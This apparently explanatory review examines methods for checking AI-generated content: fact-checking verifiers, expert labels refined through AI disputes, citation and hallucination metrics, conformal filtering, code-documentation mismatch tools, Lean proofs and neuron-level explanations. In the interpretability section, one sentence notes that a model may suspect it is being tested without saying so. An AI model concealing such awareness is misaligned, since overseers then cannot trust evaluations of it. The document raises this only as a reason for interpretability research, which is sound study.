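| EAVer | 3.1 | 73 / 74 | 58% / 64% |

EAVer is the most accurate system overall and runs a fifth as many searches as the system with the next fewest, but it still passes more than a third of the wrong claims. Before training, the same small model passed about 90% of them. The verdict scores cover only claims whose wording closely matched the answer key, so they leave out mistakes on claims that a verifier dropped or badly reworded.

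*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when necessary. It first maps which people, places and things the sentence connects. If the connections are short and all joined together, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks the connections one by one, rewrites the doubtful parts as new claims and searches again. Across five underlying models, it had a better average score than the other methods tested.

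Their main test set has 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses. To build it, they took claims that people had already labelled and had GPT-5.1 match them to the sentences they came from. Two annotators reviewed 500 matches and agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of them. As with the check of claim splitting, this shows that the matching worked, but not whether the original labels were right.

### How well specialists check research reports

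For research reports, the answer key usually comes from experts. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested how reliable such experts are. They recruited doctoral students who had each published a first-author paper in the field they would check, such as control theory, public health or environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions, which three AI research systems answered with reports. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. There were 15 reports in all, which implies only five students. The students had to pass a hidden test to receive full pay.

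The hidden test mixed claims with known answers in with the ordinary ones. To make false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes they had seen research systems make. These changes included crediting a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification, and extending a result to a new field. The researchers then had to confirm only that the change had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim from scratch. For true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a particular statistic. A model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each statement. About a month after the main study, the specialists saw how the hidden claims had been made and agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

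Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false and 23 were true. Without AI verdicts, the specialists judged 87 claims (60.8%) correctly. Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and since only 23 claims were true, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. This is strong evidence that specialists miss subtle errors in their own fields, but it doesn't mean they would misjudge 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, where far more are true.

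The specialists then went through three rounds of disputes (the paper counts four, including the unaided one). In each round, an AI verifier checked the claims. Where it disagreed with the current label, it gave a verdict and its reasons, and the specialist decided whether its evidence was better. The specialists knew that the verifiers could be wrong but not how good they were. The verifiers were stronger each round, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

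### Better judgement or growing agreement?

The specialists could have improved simply by copying increasingly accurate models. Huang's team published how often the specialists and the verifier were right in the first round of disputes, and converting those percentages into claims gives this breakdown:

| Before the dispute | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
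| Only the verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists' agreement with the verifier rose from 56% of the claims to 81%. If they had simply copied it, they would have been right about 104 claims, but they were right about 115. They accepted most of its good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. The hidden answers didn't depend on the verifier's opinion, so the specialists' labels on these claims became more accurate as well as closer to the verifier's.

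The procedure missed the 16 claims that the specialist and the verifier both got wrong, because a claim is reviewed only when the verifier disagrees with its label. A stronger verifier in a later round may dispute some of those labels, but any mistake that all the verifiers share with the specialist will stay in the answer key.

General suspicion could also have raised the score, because most hidden claims were false. A specialist who became more sceptical of everything would have done better without becoming any better at telling true from false. This could explain much of the first round's improvement, but not all of the final result, since the specialists made 13 mistakes and rejecting every claim would have produced 23. They must have correctly accepted at least ten of the 23 true claims and caught at least 107 of the 120 false ones.

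The study also had no comparison group that rechecked its claims without AI help, so part of the gain may have come from the rechecking itself. The three later rounds made up about 35% of the specialists' total working time. A fair test would give another group the same extra time but no verifier.

The 478 ordinary claims in the test set have no independent answers, so their labels come solely from the labelling process. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such labels could drift towards the models' tendencies, and they plan to bring specialists back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. Of the claims that weren't deliberately false, 27% were labelled unsupported. The sampling favoured important claims and ones that a model had already flagged as doubtful, so this figure isn't an error rate for research reports in general.

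### The accuracy and cost of checking a research report

Huang's team used the finished labels to compare automatic verifiers, including their own, DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for the context of a claim, searches for relevant papers and summarises them. It then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if necessary. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking, also searches and reads but doesn't generate such detailed questions about each document.

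All the verifiers in this table used GPT-4.1. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, and the costs are based on December 2025 prices.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
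| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 75% | 12% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a verifier that marked every claim as supported would have been more accurate than SAFE or VeriScore. Those two systems rely on short extracts from search results and tend to label a claim "unsupported" when no extract contains it. GPT-Researcher is too lenient and accepts documents as evidence when they are merely about the right topic. Letting it search more raised its cost to $0.28 per claim and slightly lowered its accuracy.

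SAFE caught 80% of the wrong claims in the research reports but only about 35% of those in Zheng's tests. Its rate was higher on the reports mainly because it flagged most of their claims, whether right or wrong.

DeepFact-Eval is the best of the five, but checking a report of 300 claims with it would cost about $350. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to about $63 but lowers the detection rate from 75% to 56%. With the stronger GPT-5 as its model, DeepFact-Eval was 87.2% accurate.

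DeepFact-Eval's lead may be partly circular, since versions of it raised the disputes in the last two rounds and so influenced the labels. Huang's team therefore also tested it on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, where it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After reviewing the disagreements, they estimated its true accuracy at 94.7%. However, reviewing only the disagreements could raise the score but not lower it, because claims that both the verifier and the label got wrong were never checked. The team also left seven of the 29 disagreements unresolved, and for their estimate they assumed that these would have split the same way as the rest.

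### Why checking citations is not enough

A cheaper test of a research report is to open each source it cites and see whether the source supports the claim. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, did this for 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. A model scored every pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. One of their two measures is the average of these scores, and the other is the share of pairs with full support:

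```
strong support rate = pairs with full support / all claim-source pairs
```

OpenAI's system scored 71%, Qwen's 69%, Perplexity's 56% and Gemini's 55%. These figures only approximate the share of claims that the sources support. If a sentence cites two papers that each support half of it, the test records two partial matches and no full ones, even though the papers together support the whole sentence. The figures also don't measure how many of the claims are true.

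The calculation leaves out claims without citations, so a report whose cited claims are all supported could score 100% even if the rest were invented. Citations can also be sparse. Perplexity's reports averaged about 25 claim-source pairs and Qwen's about 117, though Perplexity's reports were much shorter.

Sources can also be wrong. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked research systems to write articles on 100 subjects that already had recent, carefully reviewed Wikipedia articles. They then counted the statements that contradicted the cited sources and those that contradicted Wikipedia. For an open-source research agent running on GPT-5, 3.1% of statements contradicted its own sources and 10.5% contradicted Wikipedia. All nine systems for which they report both figures contradicted Wikipedia more often than their own sources. These figures are only estimates, because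 Wikipedia can also be wrong and a model made the comparisons. They still show that a system can follow its sources fairly closely and contradict a well-reviewed article.

The same agent running on GPT-4.1 contradicted its own sources in only 2.9% of statements, the lowest figure in the study, but contradicted Wikipedia in 24.7%. It gave so few citations that Wang and colleagues found cited support for only 7.3% of its statements. Because it had few cited sources to contradict, the 2.9% figure doesn't show that it represented them accurately.

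Citation checks also don't show what a report leaves out. In Wang's study, the most complete system included only 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles.

A report can also cite an accurate source that gives a misleading picture of the evidence. Huang's team found an example in SciFact, where the answer key accepts the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind that label found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A report citing only the earlier study would pass a citation check, whether its writer had missed the later research or chosen to ignore it.

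In another SciFact case, the answer key marks as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but there is good evidence that some rare variants raise the risk. A citation check should fail the claim because it is broader than the study's finding. A checker that looks only for matching words and a similar conclusion could easily pass it.

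### What the AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" counts

Some widely quoted error rates measure something quite different. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know:

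```
hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly
```

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by the number of answers it gave. A model that answered 70% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 60% would give wrong answers to 60% of the remaining 30%, or 18% of all questions.

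A model can have a low hallucination rate and still be wrong more often when it does answer. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model B | 40 | 18 | 42 | 30% | 31% |

Model B is better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, which is what the rate measures. But a reader who gets an answer has more reason to trust it if it came from Model A. The rate also can't be used to estimate errors in a long document, where a model chooses what to write about and may be able to look things up.

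### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

A system can delete doubtful claims from a text before anyone reads it, instead of scoring the finished text. *Conformal* methods set how much to delete so that the remaining text meets a target, such as a 90% chance of containing no unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh used a conformal method to produce the heavily cut answers described earlier.

One system scores each claim against the documents it retrieved to answer the question. For each document, it multiplies the document's similarity to the question by the document's similarity to the claim, and the highest result becomes the claim's score. The system then deletes claims that score below a cut-off. The score measures whether a document is on the same topic as the question and the claim, which is a weak guide to whether the document supports the claim.

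The system then sets the cut-off using a *calibration set*, a group of answers whose claims already have labels. For each answer, it finds the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim. Suppose an answer has one unsupported claim scoring 0.2 and two supported ones scoring 0.5 and 0.7. A cut-off just above 0.2 removes the unsupported claim and keeps both supported ones. If the unsupported claim scored 0.6 instead, the cut-off would have to be above 0.6, which would also remove the supported claim at 0.5.

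Finally, the system puts these cut-offs in order and picks one high enough to meet the target. With *n* calibration answers and a target of 1 − *α*, the standard rule is:

```
position in the ordered list = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
```

Rehman and Yeh had 30 calibration answers in each run. For a 90% target, the rule gives the 28th lowest cut-off. For a 95% target, it gives the 30th, which is the highest, so the most difficult calibration answer determines how much the system deletes from every new answer. This helps explain the losses. Depending on the model and the questions, answers kept 20–60% of their claims at the 90% target and only 4–31% at the 95% target.

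The guarantee applies to whole answers, so at a 90% target, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no unsupported claim, on average over random choices of calibration answers and new questions. In the experiments the figure was between 88.7% and 91.3%, about as expected for such small samples. The guarantee doesn't mean that each particular answer has a 90% chance of being fully supported. It also assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions, so a system calibrated on trivia has no guarantee for medical questions.

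Empty answers count towards the target here too. With the target set at 90%, only 74% of GPT-4o-mini's non-empty answers to one set of questions were fully supported.

The guarantee also depends on the calibration labels. In this study, the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims as supported or not. If it missed an unsupported claim in 5% of the filtered answers, the real success rate at a 90% target would be about 85%. This gap wouldn't appear in the reported results, because the same model's labels also decided whether each test answer had succeeded. Labels from people would remove that overlap but not labelling errors, since Huang's specialists, working unaided, accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims planted in reports from their own fields.

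## Tests that compare descriptions of software with the running program

Descriptions of software are relatively easy to check because a tester can usually run the program instead of searching for evidence and deciding which sources to trust. The hard part is turning the description into a test. Someone has to choose the input and the expected result, and a model that does this may misread the description. A test can therefore fail because the description is wrong, the test is wrong, or the test environment has a problem, such as a missing file. Even when the description really doesn't match the program, the failed test doesn't show which of them the developer should change.

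### The first tests of machine-written comments

In 2024 Kang and colleagues had StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each write comments for 180 Java functions. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's contained a demonstrable error. All three models are old, and the researchers chose functions with long developer comments, so these rates may not apply to current models or simpler code.

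They then tested nine existing methods for spotting bad comments on 141 comments written by GPT-3. The methods included tools trained to detect mismatches between code and comments, measures of textual similarity, and asking GPT-3 whether the code and comment disagreed. None of their results had a statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. A sample of 141 could be too small to detect a weak relationship, but a weak one would be of little use for filtering.

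Their alternative was the verifier described earlier, which turns each comment into tests. A model received the comment and the function's name and inputs, but not its code, so that it couldn't copy the real behaviour into its tests. It listed the comment's testable statements in the form "when this happens, the function does that" and wrote three tests for each. According to one comment, a function returned an empty value, `null`, if it didn't recognise a column name. When a test supplied an unknown name, the function raised an error instead, so the failed test showed which statement was wrong.

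The researchers combined the results with Bayes' rule. Suppose that tests written from accurate comments pass 80% of the time and tests written from inaccurate ones pass 60% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A comment that starts with an 80% chance of being accurate (odds of 4 to 1) and gets five passes and one failure ends up at:

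```
4 × 1.33^5 × 0.5 = about 8.4 to 1, or 89%
```

So the comment looks better after a failed test than before any testing. But in the experiments, the score worked best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass. One false statement makes a comment inaccurate, and passed tests of its other statements are little evidence about that one.

Unlike the nine earlier methods, the test score had a clear statistical relationship with accuracy. Given one accurate comment and one that misdescribed the code's behaviour, it ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The relationship is weak, and the comparison leaves out errors about the developer's intention. Some accurate comments also failed because the tests were bad. For example, when a comment warned that a function was no longer supported, the model wrote a test requiring the function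 to do nothing.

### How Cascade filters out bad tests

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks its own tests before reporting a mismatch. The main example is `startsWithAny`, a function in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any item in a list. The function treated upper and lower case as different, although its documentation said it ignored case. The error is hard to see by reading the function because another function, several layers down, does the comparison. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini directly, it usually found nothing wrong.

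Cascade handles the example as follows:

1. A model lists the behaviours in the documentation and writes a test for each. One test gives the function the text "HELLO World!" and the list item "hell", and expects the answer "true".
2. Cascade runs the tests on the existing code. The function answers "false", so this test fails. If every test had passed, or if the tests still wouldn't compile after three attempts at repair, Cascade would have stopped without reporting anything.
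3. The model receives the surrounding code with the function's contents removed, and writes a new version from the documentation.
4. Cascade runs the same tests on the new version. This version ignores case, as documented, so the test passes.
5. Cascade reports a mismatch if at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the new, and no test did the reverse.

The other possible results show why the last two steps help:

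| Test | Old code | New code | What Cascade concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HELLO World!" begins with "hell" | Fails | Passes | The documentation and the old code disagree |
| "hello world!" does not match the list "h", "he", "world" | Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong, so it ignores the test |
| "Hello" begins with "Hell" | Passes | Passes | Nothing to report |
| "Hello" does not begin with "a" | Passes | Fails | The new code is probably wrong, so it reports nothing about this function |

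The second test is based on a misreading of the documentation, that the text must begin with every item in the list. The new code follows the documentation, so it fails the test too.

### What Cascade catches and misses

To find real mismatches, Kiecker's team read 4,474 code changes in open-source Java projects and picked out those where developers had corrected inaccurate documentation. They could still run the code for 71 of the functions. For consistent examples, they used the 71 corrected versions and 743 other documented functions from the same classes, 814 in all.

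On the 71 mismatches and their corrected versions, each stage of the tool performed like this:

| Version of the tool | Mismatches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the old code only | 41 | 27 |
| Adding the new code | 17 | 3 |
| Also requiring that no test goes from pass to fail | 15 | 2 |

The full version's precision is 88% and its detection rate is 21%. The extra steps removed 25 of the 27 false alarms, but also 26 of the 41 correct reports. Kiecker and colleagues accept this tradeoff because developers stop using tools that waste their time. Most misses happened because the tests wouldn't compile or no test exposed the mismatch.

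Half of those examples were wrong, far more than in ordinary projects. When the researchers lowered that share to 10%, precision fell to 39%. Cascade raised 31 false alarms across all 814 consistent examples, or about 4%. The team assumed that the 743 extra functions were correctly documented because the developers had left them alone, so some of these alarms could be real mismatches. Cascade still did better than asking the same model directly, which had a precision of 10–20% when 10% of the examples were wrong. Flagging functions at random would have achieved 10%.

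The new code is also an imperfect check on the tests, because the same model writes both. The two false alarms in the smaller set occurred because the documentation left a detail unspecified and the model made the same wrong assumption in the code and the tests.

The team also ran versions of Cascade on current Java, C# and Rust projects, mostly with an older and cheaper model. They found 13 previously unknown mismatches serious enough to report, and 10 have since been fixed. One was in a C# function for generating random numbers, where the documentation was correct but the code crashed when the lower limit was very high. In the nine projects with published counts, Cascade raised 74 flags, of which 30 were real mismatches, including 17 minor ones. The team checked 34 projects, so any false alarms in the other 25 would lower the share of flags that were real.

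People wrote all of this documentation. If Cascade detected errors and raised false alarms at the same rates on machine-written comments, and a fifth of those comments were wrong, about 58% of its flags would be correct. It would still miss almost four in five errors, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a comment is accurate.

### Why leaving something out is not an error

Good documentation leaves out most of what is in the code. A description of the clean-up program doesn't need to mention the variable that counts deleted files, because readers want to know what the program does and can mostly ignore how it does it. An omission becomes a problem when it leads readers to assume something false. If the program also emptied every subfolder, a description that mentioned only the files in the main folder could be accurate in every sentence, and someone who relied on it could still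 lose data.

Models asked to find any inconsistency tend to report harmless omissions too. *DocPrism* (Xu and Holmes, 2025) gives the example of a C++ function documented as returning the value at a given position in a list. The code first moves to the start of the list, a detail that callers don't need to know, but a model reported its omission from the documentation as a possible source of incorrect results.

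A model asked simply to find inconsistencies between documentation and code flagged 94% of 52 Python functions. Defining harmless omissions and telling the model not to report them didn't help, and one version of these instructions raised the figure to 98%. DocPrism instead gives the model a form that asks separately whether any core part of the documentation is missing from the code, whether the code correctly does what the documentation describes, and whether any code is undocumented. An ordinary program then deletes the answers about undocumented code. This cut the share of functions flagged to 14% and raised accuracy from 14% to 94%.

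The researchers had used those 52 functions while designing the tool, so wider tests are better evidence. On a labelled set of 124 Python functions, which includes the original 52, DocPrism caught 9 of 14 mismatches and raised 5 false alarms. Across 1,615 functions in four programming languages, it flagged 15%, and the researchers judged 62% of those flags correct. They read the tool's output when judging most of the flags, which may have inclined them to agree with it.

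DocPrism checks one function at a time without running the code. In Python, eight of its nine incorrect reports came from missing information about what another function did. For example, it flagged the claim that a function printed "bug information" because the code got that information by calling a function named `info`. Running the program would show what the function printed.

Cascade mostly avoids flagging harmless omissions because it writes tests only from what is in the documentation. It can still find an omission that matters if the model bases a test on a natural assumption that is false. In a Rust finance library, it tested whether a function called `set_value` returned the new value. The function returned the difference between the new and old values, which the documentation didn't mention. The developers fixed this. DocPrism's filter could have deleted the same finding as an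 undocumented detail.

### Asking a model to judge recorded behaviour

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) reverses Cascade's procedure. A conventional test generator runs the program and records what it does, and then a model checks whether the recorded behaviour fits the documentation. In one example, a function was meant to extract the package name "line" from "line.separator", but the researchers had planted a bug that made it return "ine". The generator wrote a test recording "ine" as the result, and the model had to detect that this contradicted the documentation.

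METAMON prompts a model five times about each result, then five more times about its opposite, such as "the result is not 'ine'". A consistent model should reverse its verdict. The tool adds up the answers and reports a mismatch if the total is negative. When the researchers left out the reversed questions, a negative total identified wrong results no better than chance.

The tool had a precision of 72% and a detection rate of 48% on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, of which half were wrong. A stricter threshold raised precision to about 93% but reduced detection to 20%. Every wrong pair already contained a test that exposed the planted bug, so these figures don't measure one of the hardest steps, which is finding such a test. The model, GPT-3.5, made elementary mistakes, such as treating one half as smaller than one third.

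The three tools' headline results come from quite different tests:

| Tool | Final decision | Test material | Share wrong | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Running tests on old and new code | Mismatches that developers had corrected | 50% | 88% | 21% |
| Cascade | The same | The same, with more consistent examples | 10% | 39% | 21% |
| METAMON | A model judging recorded behaviour | Planted bugs | 50% | 72% | 48% |
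| DocPrism | A model reading code and documentation | Existing Python functions | 11% | 64% | 64% |

If only 10% of METAMON's pairs had been wrong, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given it a precision of about 22%. DocPrism appears to perform best at a realistic base rate, but its detection rate is based on only 14 mismatches and could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. It also counts discrepancies that running the program might never reveal, such as a documented data type that differs from the one in the code. These figures therefore aren't enough to conclude that reading code works better than running it.

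### Scores for descriptions of whole repositories

Some tools describe an entire repository, meaning all of a project's code and related files. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a repository into modules, has agents describe each module, and combines the results into an overview. In the paper's tests on seven projects of 86,000 to 1.4 million lines of code, CodeWiki scored 68.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the commercial tool DeepWiki and 50.1% and 47.1% for two open-source tools.

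These percentages measure coverage. Models read a project's official documentation and turn it into a rubric, a weighted list of things a description should include. Three models, one of which also helped write the rubrics, then judge whether the generated text adequately covers each item. They work from the text and the rubric, without running the program or comparing each claim with the code.

A small rubric for the clean-up program shows the problem:

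| Rubric item | Weight | Covered by the earlier description? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains which files the program deletes | 2 | Yes |
| Explains what happens if the folder is missing | 1 | Yes |
| Explains what the program writes to its log | 1 | No |

The description would score 3 out of 4, or 75%, including one point for its false claim that the program stops with an error when the folder is missing. A judge might notice a claim that conflicts with the rubric, but this rubric requires only an explanation. Errors about things the rubric doesn't cover don't lower the score, and neither does repeating a mistake from outdated official documentation.

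CodeWiki's higher score is therefore some evidence that it covers more of what developers chose to document. It scored higher than DeepWiki on five of the seven projects. Hoang and colleagues also asked three people to compare descriptions of three projects, and these reviewers preferred CodeWiki's in seven of nine comparisons. But nobody has systematically checked the rubrics by hand, and neither the scores nor the preferences give an error rate. Estimating one would require checking a random sample of claims against the code or the running program.

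### What a formal proof certifies

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, whereas a formal proof can cover every input. The proof derives a statement from definitions and basic axioms, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Much recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proof, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages to cross-check the result.

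The checker certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the English sentence beside it. Suppose someone proves that the clean-up program deletes only files for which `age_in_days` returns more than 30, then writes that the program "never deletes a file that anyone has edited in the past month". If `age_in_days` counts from the day the file was created, that description is false even though the proof is valid. Definitions can mislead in mathematics too. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is provable there, though it isn't true in ordinary arithmetic.

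People therefore have to read the formal statement and its definitions, even if a machine checks the proof. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, so machines checked it, and people read the short statement of the hypothesis and its definitions. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, using several independent checkers.

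A paper can also describe a different proof from the one the machine checked. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof therefore supports the result, but not the argument in the paper.

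Experts can also disagree about what a proved statement means. OpenAI's model proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a set of equations used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the first part of a well-known prize problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official description of the problem accepts this kind of existence proof only if it also establishes further properties. It adds that OpenAI's press release claimed results about wider theories that the released code doesn't cover. Rerunning the Lean checker wouldn't settle either objection, because both are about how the formal statement relates to the prose.

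Fewer results may be certified than an announcement suggests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Before relying on a manuscript, a reader needs to know whether it has a Lean proof and whether the formal statement matches the result described in the text.

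Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that start-ups and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are building systems that use Lean to prove that a program behaves only as designed. Suppose such a system analysed a library (code that other programs use) and proved that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would establish more than any practical amount of ordinary testing could.

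Calling that library "verified" without further detail would still mislead many readers. The proof covers only memory errors, so the library could still return a wrong answer. It also covers only the test programs, and may not hold for other programs that use the library or for larger inputs. If the system had fixed a bug before completing the proof, the proof would apply to the repaired code and not to older copies still in use.

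Someone also has to decide which properties to prove. Metz points out that verification starts with a formal specification of how an application should behave, and that the application's designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. A proof that the clean-up program deletes only files older than 30 days would be no help if company policy required some of those files to be kept for seven years.

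## Tests that compare descriptions of a neural network with its internal states

A neural network consists mostly of numbers adjusted during training, which, unlike a program's code, don't show what each step does. Researchers want to know what happens inside language models partly because a model's answers can leave it out. For example, a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic notes that only trained researchers can interpret the results of older tools for examining networks, so having a language model describe the network in plain English is appealing.

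No reference text exists for checking a description of a network's internal states. The text the network was reading can show whether a claim about that text is right, but not whether the network stored the fact or used it. Researchers therefore base their tests on what they can record, including activations, the lists of numbers that a language model produces at each layer for each word or piece of a word. A *neuron* is a single unit of the network, and its activity at each position is one number.

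### Predicting a neuron's activity

In 2023 OpenAI researchers automated a test of neuron descriptions. One model reads passages in which a neuron is very active and describes what they have in common. A second model sees only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each word. The score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activity *a*:

```
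score = Σ (p − mean p)(a − mean a)
        / √( Σ (p − mean p)² × Σ (a − mean a)² )
```

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activity, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Suppose a neuron responds to citrus fruit, and two descriptions of it lead to these predictions:

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "fruit" | Predicted from "citrus fruit" |
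|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| orange | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| apple | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| pear | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.54** | **0.99** |

The label "fruit" is too broad, but it still scores 0.54. In a 100-word passage with the same four fruits and 96 unrelated words, it would score 0.74, because it would correctly predict no activity on nearly all the words.

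Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a single description tends to be vague. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found about five distinct concepts per neuron in one Llama model. They wrote a separate description for each concept and revised it repeatedly to raise its score. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

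A description can predict a neuron's activity well and still be wrong about what causes it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. One neuron is described as detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, but it responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its scans. If that hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients, the description will score well until someone tests it on scans from other hospitals.

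Scores are also unreliable for rare concepts. One common score for image networks is the chance that a neuron is more active on an image containing the concept than on one without it. By Yan and colleagues' formula, if 5% of 10,000 test images contain the concept, the measured score is within about 0.06 of the true score with at least 95% probability. If only one image in 1,000 contains it, the guaranteed margin grows to 0.43, which is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of many candidate descriptions widens the margin further, because one may score well by luck.

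### Turning activations into text and back

The paired models described earlier, which turn an activation into English and back, are called *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models and released others for open models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the network it describes:

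1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its instructions and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only this description and produces a new list of numbers.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

If *h* is an activation, *V*(*h*) its description and *R*(*V*(*h*)) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

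```
error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

fraction of variance explained
  = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation
```

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect copy would score 1. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the network, the verbalizer produced nonsense. So they first trained both copies on passages in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about after reading some text. A penalty for moving too far from this style helps keep later descriptions readable.

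### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 accurately described the text that the model was reading. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the checkable claims in the NLA's descriptions, sort them by how specific they were, and compare them with the text.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
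| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the text. For example, when describing a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to repeated themes than to single details. Haiku made some mistakes as a judge. The check also doesn't measure the error rate for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the main reason for having an NLA.

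The released NLAs for open models seem to do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the NLAs' claims. Some of these claims may still be correct, because the judge had only the text before the activation and could mark an accurate claim about the model's prediction of what came next as unsupported. Others were wrong. For example, when a text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, one description gave three invented names instead.

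Yet the same descriptions carried enough information for a model that saw nothing else to pick the text's real continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as rebuilding improved. In the Claude NLAs, false claims didn't become rarer. Neither result gives much reason to expect more training of this kind to make the descriptions accurate.

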